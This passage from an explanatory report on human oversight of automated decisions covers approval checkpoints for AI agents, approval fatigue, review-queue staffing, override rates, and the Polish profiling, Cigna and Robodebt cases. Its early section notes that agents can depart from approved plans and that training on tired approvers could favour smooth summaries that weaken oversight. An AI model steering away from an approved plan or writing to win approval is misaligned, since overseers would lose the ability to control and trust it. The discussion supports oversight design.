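The gates described so far hold one decision per case, but an AI agent pursues a task through many linked actions, choosing the next one as it goes. A lender's agent might fetch a credit bureau file, ask the applicant for a bank statement, merge two customer records, calculate a score, write a letter and send it. The lender has to decide which of these steps should wait for a person's approval.

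Requiring approval for every action gives the closest control but becomes unworkable the fastest. If an agent takes 40 steps for each of 360 declined applicants a day, it produces 14,400 requests, which would take one person 20 hours to review at five seconds each. Most requests would be for trivial steps such as opening a file, so the approver would have little reason to expect the next one to matter.

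With approval per plan, the agent sets out what it intends to do and a person agrees once. That takes far less time, but the agent's actions may not match the plan. The agent may meet something unexpected partway through and change course, or the plan may leave out an important detail. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A lender that approves plans should at least have the software stop the agent when it departs from one.

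The remaining option is to let the agent work freely and require approval only for steps that are hard to undo. The routing formula supports this. If a wrong step costs €5 to reverse, a €10 review is a waste even when the step is certain to be wrong, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves only €3 on average. *L* is much larger for sending a refusal or making a payment.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) that organisations define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. These could cover high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in medical or legal matters, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making payments. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, for example when an agent tries to access a database outside its normal work. The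 authority also recommends that approval requests be short and easy to understand, and that organisations regularly check whether the oversight is working.

The trigger for unusual behaviour is a useful addition because a list of irreversible actions can miss harm that builds up through reversible ones. Merging two customer records, for example, is easy to undo at first. But if the agent merges the electrician's record with a stranger's and then calculates her score, the only step that needs approval is the letter, which accurately reports that score. To catch the error, the approver would have to see how the agent reached the score. Darapaneni and colleagues call for an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the action and its effect. A line on the lender's screen reading "Two records merged on name alone" would help the approver more than a log of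 all 40 steps.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a compromise between approving single steps and approving whole plans. The agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes at once, so that a reviewer can judge related actions together. Software can first run the checks that need no judgment, such as whether two dates of birth match. Batch review works well for documents and database entries that the agent can prepare as drafts, but not for an email to the applicant's employer, because the harm would be done before the reviewer saw the batch.

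### Approval fatigue

In a paper published in August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Users who must repeatedly approve prompts stop paying close attention. Because the agent now does the work, they also get out of practice and lose track of the task's current state, so they have less to go on when an important request arrives. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

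Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not measure it in a deployed system. Developers often treat user approval as a sign that an agent has done well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would further weaken the next round of approvals.

Their evidence is uneven. It includes long-standing research on automation, newer studies of people who write essays or code with AI, and developers' own accounts of boredom. None of it directly tests an official who approves an agent's work on benefit claims. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already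 under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle how long the decline in skill would last.

The person who approves an agent's steps is often the person who asked for the task and wants it finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating these roles, so that no one oversees an agent whose output they benefit from approving. This part of their argument applies easily to consequential decisions. For example, a loan officer on commission should not approve the work of an agent that prepares that officer's own loans.

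Published figures on approvals come mainly from software development. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. The company used this figure to help argue for automating some approvals, and warned that constant prompting leads people to stop reading the prompts.

An approval rate of 93%, like a low override rate, can result from either careful review or inattention. Suppose 5% of an agent's requests are bad, and careful users catch 60% of them while wrongly rejecting 4% of the good ones. They will approve 93.2% of all requests. A user who rejects 7% at random, without reading any, will approve 93%. Planting errors among the requests would show the difference, because a careful user would catch about 60 in 100 and a careless one about seven.

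In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the coding agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each action before it takes effect to watching the agent and stepping in.

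Looser supervision may be a sensible trade-off for a programmer who can restore yesterday's code, but an organisation that makes consequential decisions has less freedom to adopt it. A Californian health plan could let an agent collect medical records this way, but a clinician would still have to decide whether to refuse the treatment.

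## Review queues and the time reviewers have

A review queue is the set of cases that an organisation holds for a person to decide. The length of the queue and the number of people working on it largely determine how long each review can last, regardless of the organisation's procedures. None of the standards for reviewers in Colorado, the UK, California or the AI Act sets a minimum time per case. The EDPS asks organisations to allow "appropriate and sufficient time" and notes that the amount depends on the task. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

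### Minutes per case

Suppose the lender wants underwriters to review all 360 daily declines, and a proper review takes 12 minutes. That makes 4,320 minutes of work a day. An underwriter on an eight-hour day has perhaps 360 productive minutes after breaks, meetings and training. The lender therefore needs 12 underwriters if they are busy for all of those minutes, or 15 if it plans for them to be busy 80% of the time.

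If the lender employs only six underwriters, each case gets six minutes, and scrutiny falls by much more than half. Suppose a 12-minute review consists of two minutes to read the application, seven to compare the credit file with the form and bank statements, and three to record the decision and the reasons. Reading and recording are hard to shorten, so an underwriter with six minutes has one minute left for the comparison, the step that would reveal the stranger's debt in the electrician's file.

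Twelve underwriters can keep up with 360 new cases a day only if none of them is absent. If one is ill for a week, the other 11 can review 330 cases a day, and 150 cases are left over by Friday. The full team of 12 never clears that backlog, because new cases take up all its time. A team of 15 can review 450 cases a day and would still get through all 360 with one person away.

### Why waits rise steeply near full load

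Even a team with enough capacity on average will have a queue, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Queueing theory has a simple formula for one reviewer when both arrivals and review times are random. If *S* is the average review time and ρ is the load, meaning the share of time the reviewer is busy, a case waits on average

*S* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

before its review begins. With 12-minute reviews, the wait is 48 minutes at 80% load and 228 minutes at 95%.

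The formula follows from how often the queue has each length. In the long run, the queue grows from three cases to four as often as it shrinks from four to three, and the same is true for every other pair of adjacent lengths, so each length is ρ times as likely as the one below it. The average number of cases present, including the one under review, is then ρ/(1 − ρ), which is four at 80% load and 19 at 95%. A new case waits 12 minutes for each of them.

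The model assumes that review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, the average waits would be half as long, 24 minutes and 114 minutes, but they would still rise by the same proportion.

A pool of reviewers who share one queue does much better, because a case can go to whoever is free first. The table compares one reviewer with a pool of 15 under the same assumptions.

| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, pool of 15 | Cases a day for the pool |
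|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 minutes | 1 minute | 360 |
| 90% | 108 minutes | 5 minutes | 405 |
| 95% | 228 minutes | 13 minutes | 428 |
| 99% | 1,188 minutes | 76 minutes | 446 |

The first 45 extra cases a day barely affect the average wait, but the last 18 add about an hour to it. A manager who adds work gradually may therefore not notice a problem until the team is almost at capacity.

These are long-run averages for cases that arrive throughout the day. If the lender's system released all 360 declines at 9 a.m., 15 underwriters would need 288 minutes to review them, and most applicants would wait for hours even though the team was only 80% loaded.

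Reviewers can also shorten the queue by working faster, and a small change has a large effect. If the single reviewer at 95% load spends ten minutes on each case instead of 12, the load falls to 79% and the average wait from 228 minutes to 38. A manager who monitors only waiting times would see a great improvement but not whether the reviews had become less careful. Targets can also push reviewers to work faster. The EDPS reports that in Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, targets that favoured volume contributed to staff processing notices without proper review. It also cites aviation research indicating that time pressure can worsen automation bias, so hurried reviewers may both check less and trust the system more.

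### Which file comes first

When a reviewer must approve decisions before they go out, the order of the queue determines only how long each applicant waits. But if declines go out at six o'clock whether or not anyone has reviewed them, the order also determines which applicants get a review.

Reviewing files in order of arrival is simple and looks fair, but it ignores deadlines. Reviewing the file with the nearest deadline first prevents late reviews as long as the team can keep up. When it can't, the lender has to choose between files, and can do so by comparing how much loss each minute of review is likely to prevent. This is *p·s·L* from the approval gate calculation (the chance that the decline is wrong, times the share of errors reviewers catch, times the loss from an uncaught error), divided by the length of the review in minutes. The examples below assume that reviewers catch 60% of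 errors.

| File | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Review time | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payslip is missing | 10% | €500 | 5 minutes | €6.00 |
| The bureau matched on name alone | 15% | €500 | 12 minutes | €3.75 |
| Complicated business accounts | 5% | €2,000 | 30 minutes | €2.00 |

Ordering by uncertainty alone would put the name match first, and ordering by possible harm would put the business accounts first. Ordering by loss prevented per minute would start with the payslip, and makes the best use of reviewers' time when they can't get to every file in a day. But it would leave the business accounts until last every day, so the applicants with the most to lose might never get a review. The lender can prevent this by moving any file to the front once it has waited a set time, or by reserving some hours for long reviews.

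Batching, or handling similar files together, saves the time it takes to switch between tasks and lets an underwriter notice patterns, such as six files in a row with a doubtful name match. Deciding files in a batch is riskier than reading them in a batch, because when the software has a button that confirms 50 declines at a time, reviewers can clear the queue fastest by not reading the files.

If underwriters choose their own files, the difficult ones tend to stay in the queue. Random assignment avoids this and lets the lender compare reviewers fairly. An underwriter who reviews 24 files a day completes 480 in four weeks. If one underwriter overrides ten of those while colleagues with similar files override about 34, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some files still need a specialist, such as someone who can read business accounts, but dividing the pool lengthens waits.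 If the lender gave each of its 15 underwriters a separate queue, the average wait at 80% load would rise from about one minute to 48 minutes.

### Hiding the system's answer

The EDPS suggests that auditors examine whether reviewers should record a provisional view before they see the system's output, and gives the example of radiology workflows that encourage clinicians to make their own assessment first. It recommends this approach for non-urgent tasks, because the reviewer has to assess each case from the beginning.

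This method fails if the queue contains only declines, because the underwriter knows that the system rejected every applicant even when the score is hidden. To conceal the system's decision, the lender would have to mix in some applications that the system approved. Adding 90 approvals to the 360 declines would raise the daily work to 5,400 minutes and, at 80% load, the team from 15 underwriters to 19. The lender would also find some of the bad loans that nobody appeals. The order of the queue can also reveal the decision, for instance if the files with the lowest scores always come first.

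### What an override rate leaves out

Organisations often use the override rate as evidence that review is real, but it combines justified overrides with mistaken ones. With the symbols used for approval gates, where *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers mistakenly override, the rate is

*p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

The overturn rate alone can't show what share of declines are wrong, what share of those the underwriters catch, and what share of correct declines they overturn. If 18 of the 360 daily declines are wrong, and the underwriters catch 60% of these but also overturn 4% of the correct ones, the overturn rate is 6.8%. As with the approval of an agent's requests, someone choosing at random could match that rate. The table shows how different the results would be over ten days.

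| | Underwriters who read the files | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong declines overturned | 108 of 180 | 12 of 180 |
| Correct declines overturned | 137 of 3,420 | 233 of 3,420 |
| Override rate | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 44% | 5% |

If an uncaught error costs €500 and a mistaken override €200, the underwriters' overrides prevent €54,000 in losses and cause about €27,000. The random overrides prevent about €6,000 and cause about €47,000.

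Only 44% of the underwriters' overrides are right, mostly because errors in the system's declines are rare. If the lender improved its system so that only 1% of declines were wrong, the same underwriters, with the same skill, would override 4.6% of declines, and only 13% of their overrides would be right.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Spanish police use a system called Viogén to judge how much danger someone faces from domestic violence. According to the EDPS, outside auditors found that officers accepted what it recommended 95% of the time. The system may have been wrong 5% of the time and the officers corrected every mistake, or it may have been wrong much more often and they missed most of its mistakes.

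### Checking the reviewers' work

To find out which explanation is right, an organisation needs information from outside the normal queue.

#### Random samples

The lender can have someone thoroughly re-examine a random sample of the declines its underwriters upheld. If none of 300 sampled files is wrong, the error rate is probably below about 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. This lender would be very unlikely to find none, because its underwriters uphold about 336 declines a day and about seven of those, or 2%, are wrong. A sample of 300 would contain about six wrong declines.

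Re-examining 300 files at 12 minutes each takes 60 hours, or ten working days for one underwriter. The lender can spare that time every month, but if only 15 of the 300 applicants are self-employed, finding no errors among them leaves open an error rate of up to 18% for that group. To lower that limit to 1%, the lender would have to sample 300 self-employed applicants. The calculation also assumes that the examiner recognises every error. An examiner who recognises 60% of errors and finds none has shown only that the rate is below about 1.7%. One who relies on the same faulty bureau file as the underwriter may miss the electrician's case again.

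The EDPS recommends representative samples and closer checks on high-risk or low-confidence cases. It also points out that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed, leaving the people affected without a remedy. The lender can reduce this problem by looking for similar cases whenever it finds an error. If a sampled file contains a debt matched on name alone, the lender can search the records for every other decline with the same kind of match.

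#### Second reviews

A second reviewer can work in sequence, checking a colleague's decision, or in parallel, without knowing that decision. The EDPS says parallel review reduces the bias from the first judgement, and this also makes it more useful for measurement. Sending 5% of files to a second underwriter adds 18 reviews a day, which takes a little over half of one person's time.

The overlap between the two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors exist. Suppose each reviewer finds 30 genuine errors in the same files, and 18 of these are found by both. The second reviewer then caught 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding the remaining errors, their 30 errors are 60% of the total, so the files contain about 50 errors, including about eight that neither reviewer found.

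This estimate tends to be too low, because both reviewers usually find the same easy errors. With the mix of easy and hard errors from the earlier example of two reviewers at a gate, both reviewers would find about 22 of the 50 errors, and the same calculation would estimate only about 40 errors in total.

#### Cases with known errors

An organisation can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. AESIA calls its test mode for this "forced error". The deploying organisation uses it to test staff before the system goes live, and later to train them, and analyses their responses. In AESIA's example, a system proposes an amount of family aid that doesn't match the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the mismatch, mark the proposal as wrong and indicate the correct range.

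AESIA confines this mode to test environments, so no family receives the wrong amount if the official misses a mistake. The restriction also makes the test less realistic, because officials know that someone is watching and probably expect mistakes, whereas on an ordinary day they might see hundreds of correct proposals in a row. The EDPS warns that operators become less vigilant when obvious failures are rare.

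Airports test security screeners during live work. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted the threat. The invented loan applicants suggested for approval gates would work similarly. If the lender gave each of its 15 underwriters one such file a week, it would have 60 results after four weeks. If the underwriters caught 36, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of about 12 percentage points either way. That estimate would be too imprecise to rank individual underwriters but precise enough to show that a team is no longer reading its files.

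### Poland's profiles of job seekers

Staff at Poland's job centres could override a scoring system but almost never did. From 2014, the centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, used the system to divide unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different kinds of help. When work on the system began in 2012, Poland had more than two million registered unemployed people, an average of over 5,700 per centre.

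The score used 24 pieces of data. Some, such as age, gender and disability, came from the person's registration, and the rest came from an interview in which a clerk chose from fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that around 30% of people fell into the third group, which included many with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. The centres offered this group little in practice.

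The system was officially only advisory. Clerks could accept or reject the group it proposed, but only a rejection required a written justification. According to AlgorithmWatch, early statistics showed that clerks overrode the result in just under 1% of cases, mostly because they had no time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The later study *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) put the share of corrected profiles below 4%.

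The clerks had problems besides their workload. The EDPS reports that they lacked training and clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The ministry also kept the scoring formula secret. It had set the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group, and later raised the target to 70%. Clerks who checked whether a profile matched a person's needs were therefore applying a standard the formula was not designed to meet.

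Many job centres were dissatisfied with profiling despite the low override rate. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. The override rate is also a poor measure of accuracy. If clerks had caught 60% of wrong profiles and never overturned a correct one, a 1% override rate would mean that fewer than 2% of profiles were wrong. But Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group.

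Clerks also influenced results in ways that the override rate did not record. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, some used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks sometimes adjusted the profile by changing the answers they entered so that the system produced the group they had in mind. They then had nothing to override, and their judgement was recorded as the system's own result.

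More time would have helped the clerks, but probably not enough. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, finds that policy, organisational, professional and technological factors shaped their oversight. Even with an hour for each case, a clerk would still have worked with a secret formula and perhaps under a manager who banned overrides.

Poland's government abolished profiling in 2019 for a different reason. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than the government, had to define which personal data the system could use.

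### Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pairing was not on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off on the denial. ProPublica reported in March 2023, based on internal documents, that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

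At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At one minute each, they would take 5,000 hours. At the 12 minutes that the lender allows for a loan, they would occupy almost 240 full-time doctors for two months. No one can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors cannot have reviewed each patient's file before signing.

Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple tool for checking common, low-cost procedures, and that it does not deny care, since the patients have already been treated. They have, but they may still have to pay for the treatment. Cigna's first point is stronger, because a doctor adds little by looking at a claim that depends only on whether two codes appear together on a list. Cigna would do better to have doctors check the list. But if the question is whether a patient needed a test, the codes may not contain the answer, and someone has to read the patient's file.

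Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had rejected claims without the individual examination that state law requires. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they say they are challenging the denial of thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

The court has narrowed the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected some claims as too late and agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) named six plaintiffs, but only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remained by August 2026.

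The plaintiffs want to represent a larger class of patients, which requires the court's approval. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, both sides proposed that the plaintiffs request approval by 29 October 2026 and that written arguments on the request end on 15 March 2027. By the filing date, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides are sharing witness interviews with *Snyder*, a parallel class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The California trial is set for 30 November 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

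## Escalation paths and the power to stop a system

An escalation path is the fixed route by which a case or a problem reaches a person with more expertise or authority. If an underwriter suspects that the electrician's unpaid debt belongs to someone else, the electrician needs someone who can trace the debt, and other applicants may need someone who can stop the lender from relying on the bureau's name-matching. These problems need different routes because specialists who can settle a difficult file seldom have power over the system, and the managers who do rarely see individual files.

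### Passing on a hard case

An underwriter can escalate any file that seems too difficult, but where people review few cases, the software has to identify most of the files that need escalation. Low confidence is the easiest trigger to program. It would catch an applicant who scored 578 against a minimum of 580, but it would miss the electrician because the system treats the bureau's file as accurate.

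The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to a person. A system may detect that it is uncertain and still proceed if its designers gave it no explicit way to defer to a person. It may also fail to recognise that a case is unusual. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in Britain's National Health Service, which sometimes failed to recognise serious conditions such as heart attacks. Software that has classified a heart attack as something minor will not flag the case as uncertain and refer the patient to a doctor.

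Conflicting evidence is a better trigger for such cases because it doesn't depend on the system's estimate of its own accuracy. The electrician listed no unpaid debt on her form but the bureau's file contains one, so a simple comparison would send her application to a person. In the EDPS's example, a benefits system should alert an operator when income records contradict what a claimant declared. The EDPS also wants the system to detect undocumented hardship, which is much harder because there is no record to compare, so a claimant or caseworker has to be able to raise it directly.

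A person's circumstances can also trigger escalation. Someone in hospital, for example, may not answer a letter asking for proof. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated Australia's automated recovery of welfare debts, recommended that the welfare agency record any circumstances that affect a person's ability to respond. Markers of vulnerability should never expire automatically, and staff should contact the person before removing one.

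The file should go to whoever can resolve the doubt, even if that isn't the most senior person. In the electrician's case, the right person is an employee who can ask the creditor for the debtor's date of birth, rather than a senior underwriter with the same bureau file.

The lender should set a deadline for the specialist, say one working day, and hold the decline until then. It should also tell the electrician what is in doubt, since she may be able to prove the mistake within an hour. Similarly, the Royal Commission wanted staff not to start or continue recovering a welfare debt while a person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it. Once the specialist has decided, the lender should tell the underwriter the outcome and the reason, because underwriters who never learn which of their doubts were justified may well stop raising them.

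### Reporting a suspected fault

A system fault usually appears as a pattern across cases, so the triggers for escalating it are mostly counts. Suppose a lender's underwriters together override an average of two declines a day because of a wrong name match. If these overrides are independent, seven or more would occur by chance on about one working day in 220, so seven is a reasonable alarm threshold. With 15 underwriters sharing the files, most would see at most one of the seven and might take it for an isolated slip. The lender can spot the run only if underwriters record a reason for each override and software counts the reasons across the team.

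A jump in complaints is a slower signal. If a fault causes the system to wrongly decline four people a day and one in twenty of them appeals, it adds one appeal every five days to the usual 18 a day. Nobody would notice that in the total, but if staff sorted appeals by subject, four in a month about other people's debts would stand out. A jump in the denial rate, like the alert on total declines, reveals only large and sudden faults.

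These reports should go to a named person who can suspend the system, or part of it, without first proving what is wrong. Finding the cause may take weeks, during which the system would wrongly decline another four people each working day. The lender should therefore require a quick decision on suspension, perhaps the same day, and allow longer for the diagnosis.

In the meantime, the lender has to look after both the people who already have a decision and those still waiting. It can hold new declines of the affected kind, stop sharing the old ones with other firms, and search its records for similar matches. It should tell the underwriters who reported the fault what it found, and their colleagues what to look for until the repair is finished.

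If the lender stopped the whole system, people would have to assess all 1,200 applications a day. At 12 minutes each, that would take 40 underwriters working every productive minute. The lender has 15, who can assess 450, so another 750 applications would pile up each day. A manager facing that backlog will hesitate to stop the system. Suspending only the declines that rest on a name-only match might affect 18 applications a day, which would take less than four hours to assess. If a provider builds only one switch for the whole system, people are less likely to use it.

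### When nobody answers in time

Each escalation path needs a rule for what happens when no one responds. The software can approve the case, refuse it, keep holding it, or pass it to a manual process. The safest choice depends on whom a mistake would harm and how easily someone could undo it.

| Case awaiting an answer | Harm from wrongly letting it through | Harm from wrongly stopping it | Safer default |
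|---|---|---|---|
| A regular benefit payment, flagged for review and due today | The office overpays and may have to recover the money | A family cannot pay its rent | Pay, and review before the next payment |
| A loan application | The lender loses money and the borrower takes on an unaffordable debt | The applicant loses a purchase or borrows at a higher rate | Hold briefly, then have another underwriter assess it manually |
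| A bank payment blocked as suspected fraud | The money probably goes to a thief | A customer cannot pay a bill | Keep blocking that payment for a limited time, but leave the account open |

The benefit default works only for people who already receive the money. For a new claimant, an indefinite hold has the same effect as a refusal, so the office might make a provisional payment.

Whether a system should hold or release a suspicious payment by default depends on how soon a reviewer is likely to answer. Suppose a blocked payment of €2,000 has a 20% chance of being fraudulent. Releasing it without review costs €400 on average. If each hour of delay costs a genuine customer €10, holding the payment costs €8 an hour on average. Holding is therefore cheaper if a reviewer will answer within 50 hours, and releasing is cheaper if the wait will be longer. A payment blocked at six on Friday evening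 would wait 63 hours if the team returns at nine on Monday, so releasing it would be cheaper.

The log should record when nobody answers an escalation. If the software issues a refusal because a deadline has passed, no human was involved in the decision, so it would very likely count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if the file spent a week in someone's queue.

### Legal duties to stop and report

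Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers to let overseers halt a high-risk system in a safe state, but it does not specify when overseers must do so. Article 26(5), in the text published by Osborne Clarke, requires a deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible, without undue delay. The Act takes its definition of "risk" from product safety law, where it broadly means a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable for the intended use.

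A deployer needs only a reason to think there may be such a risk, not proof. But the words "in accordance with the instructions" leave a gap. If the lender caused the danger by ignoring the instructions, it has broken another duty, but this sentence doesn't clearly require it to suspend anything. For banks and other regulated financial institutions, following the governance rules in financial services law counts as fulfilling their duty to monitor the system. This concession mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend presumably remains.

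A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes at least a reasonable likelihood that the system caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

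For loans, jobs and benefits, the most relevant kind of serious incident is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. One mistaken rejection would probably not qualify, but a score that unlawfully disadvantages disabled applicants could. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A quick repair made without telling the authority could therefore break the law, while switching the system off would preserve the evidence.

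The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, as issued in April 2025, set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. It told agencies to give such systems a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, where practicable. Agencies also had to safely discontinue any use that did not meet minimum practices such as testing, monitoring and human oversight, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. Unlike the European duty, which follows from a suspected danger, this duty to discontinue follows from missing safeguards, so an agency that had completed every required practice could still be running a harmful system.

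### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 until late 2019, although staff, lawyers and tribunal members had objected to its central calculation. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes, software divided a benefit recipient's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to disprove the discrepancy or repay benefits.

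Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Their annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would infer A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits.

The software detected conflicting records, which is when the EDPS wants a system to alert an official. But it referred the conflict to the recipient instead of an official, and a recipient who didn't reply could end up with a debt. Compliance officers had previously examined files and sought information from employers, according to passages from the Royal Commission's report collected in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia. In January 2017 a whistleblower reported that officers could no longer check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied.

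#### The warnings

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

The pilot of the robodebt scheme gave a warning about inaccurate debts. The Royal Commission concluded that, if the full scheme matched the pilot's results, 60% of the planned interventions, or about 520,000 of 866,857, would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Decision-makers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and briefings to the minister in 2016 left out the concerns of staff. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that some public servants told the inquiry they had felt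 silenced, and that some left the service.

Warnings also came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five rulings against the scheme on 8 March 2017, according to a minister's remarks in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Such a ruling decides only one person's debt, so the software can keep raising others.

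In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney counts 220 rulings against Robodebt at the tribunal's first level, where hearings are private; the minister puts the number at 424. Carney says the government appealed none of the 220 because an appeal would have made the findings public. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 decisions, but according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that it had not considered the relevant law in those cases.

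The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key robodebt ruling. She told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is a fair point, but the department needed only a way to identify rulings that rejected the robodebt method itself.

The Royal Commission knew of a number of people with alleged debts who had died by suicide. It found that these deaths may have prompted reviews of the individual cases, but did not lead to a substantive review of the scheme.

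#### The pause and the restart

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, paused it in January 2017 to fix operational problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, was examining the scheme at the time and concluded in April that it was consistent with the law. The scheme then resumed. The Royal Commission found that two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office.

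In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled officials preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. Two months later the government said it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. It wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts from the scheme, which the Royal Commission called "neither fair nor legal", and repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

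### Who should hold the power to stop

Robodebt had plenty of triggers for escalation, but the people who could stop it were departmental leaders and ministers who expected it to save about A$1 billion. More triggers would probably have changed little. An organisation should give the power to suspend a system to someone whose budget and career don't depend on it, and let staff, lawyers and appeal reviewers report problems directly to that person.

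An independent person may stop systems too readily because they don't have to deal with the resulting backlog. Narrow suspensions keep that backlog smaller. The decision to restart needs at least as much independence as the decision to stop, because Robodebt resumed after an inquiry that relied on the departments for its information. Whoever approves a restart should see the original legal advice and test results, not only the operator's account of them.

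The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changes to how officials handle legal warnings. It said that officials who receive draft legal advice should have it finalised within three months or record why not, and that senior officials should be sent tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues. It also asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions, but the recommendation does not mention a power to suspend them.

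Article 26(5) of the AI Act has a related weakness because the deployer judges whether it has reason to suspend its own system. If it decides that it has none, it may not notify the authority. The article also might not have applied to a scheme like Robodebt, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and dividing a year's income by 26 is fixed arithmetic.

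## Human review at the request of the person affected

If the decline reaches the electrician despite every earlier check, she has to learn that a system helped to refuse her, find out about the stranger's debt, and ask a person to review the decision. The law can help her with each of these steps, but she may have to act first.

### From the notice to a new decision

In Colorado, a loan applicant's rights begin with an adverse outcome, such as a refusal. Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, the lender then has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell her how to find out where her data came from and explain her rights to correction and review. The lender can put all this in the refusal notice that federal credit law already requires.

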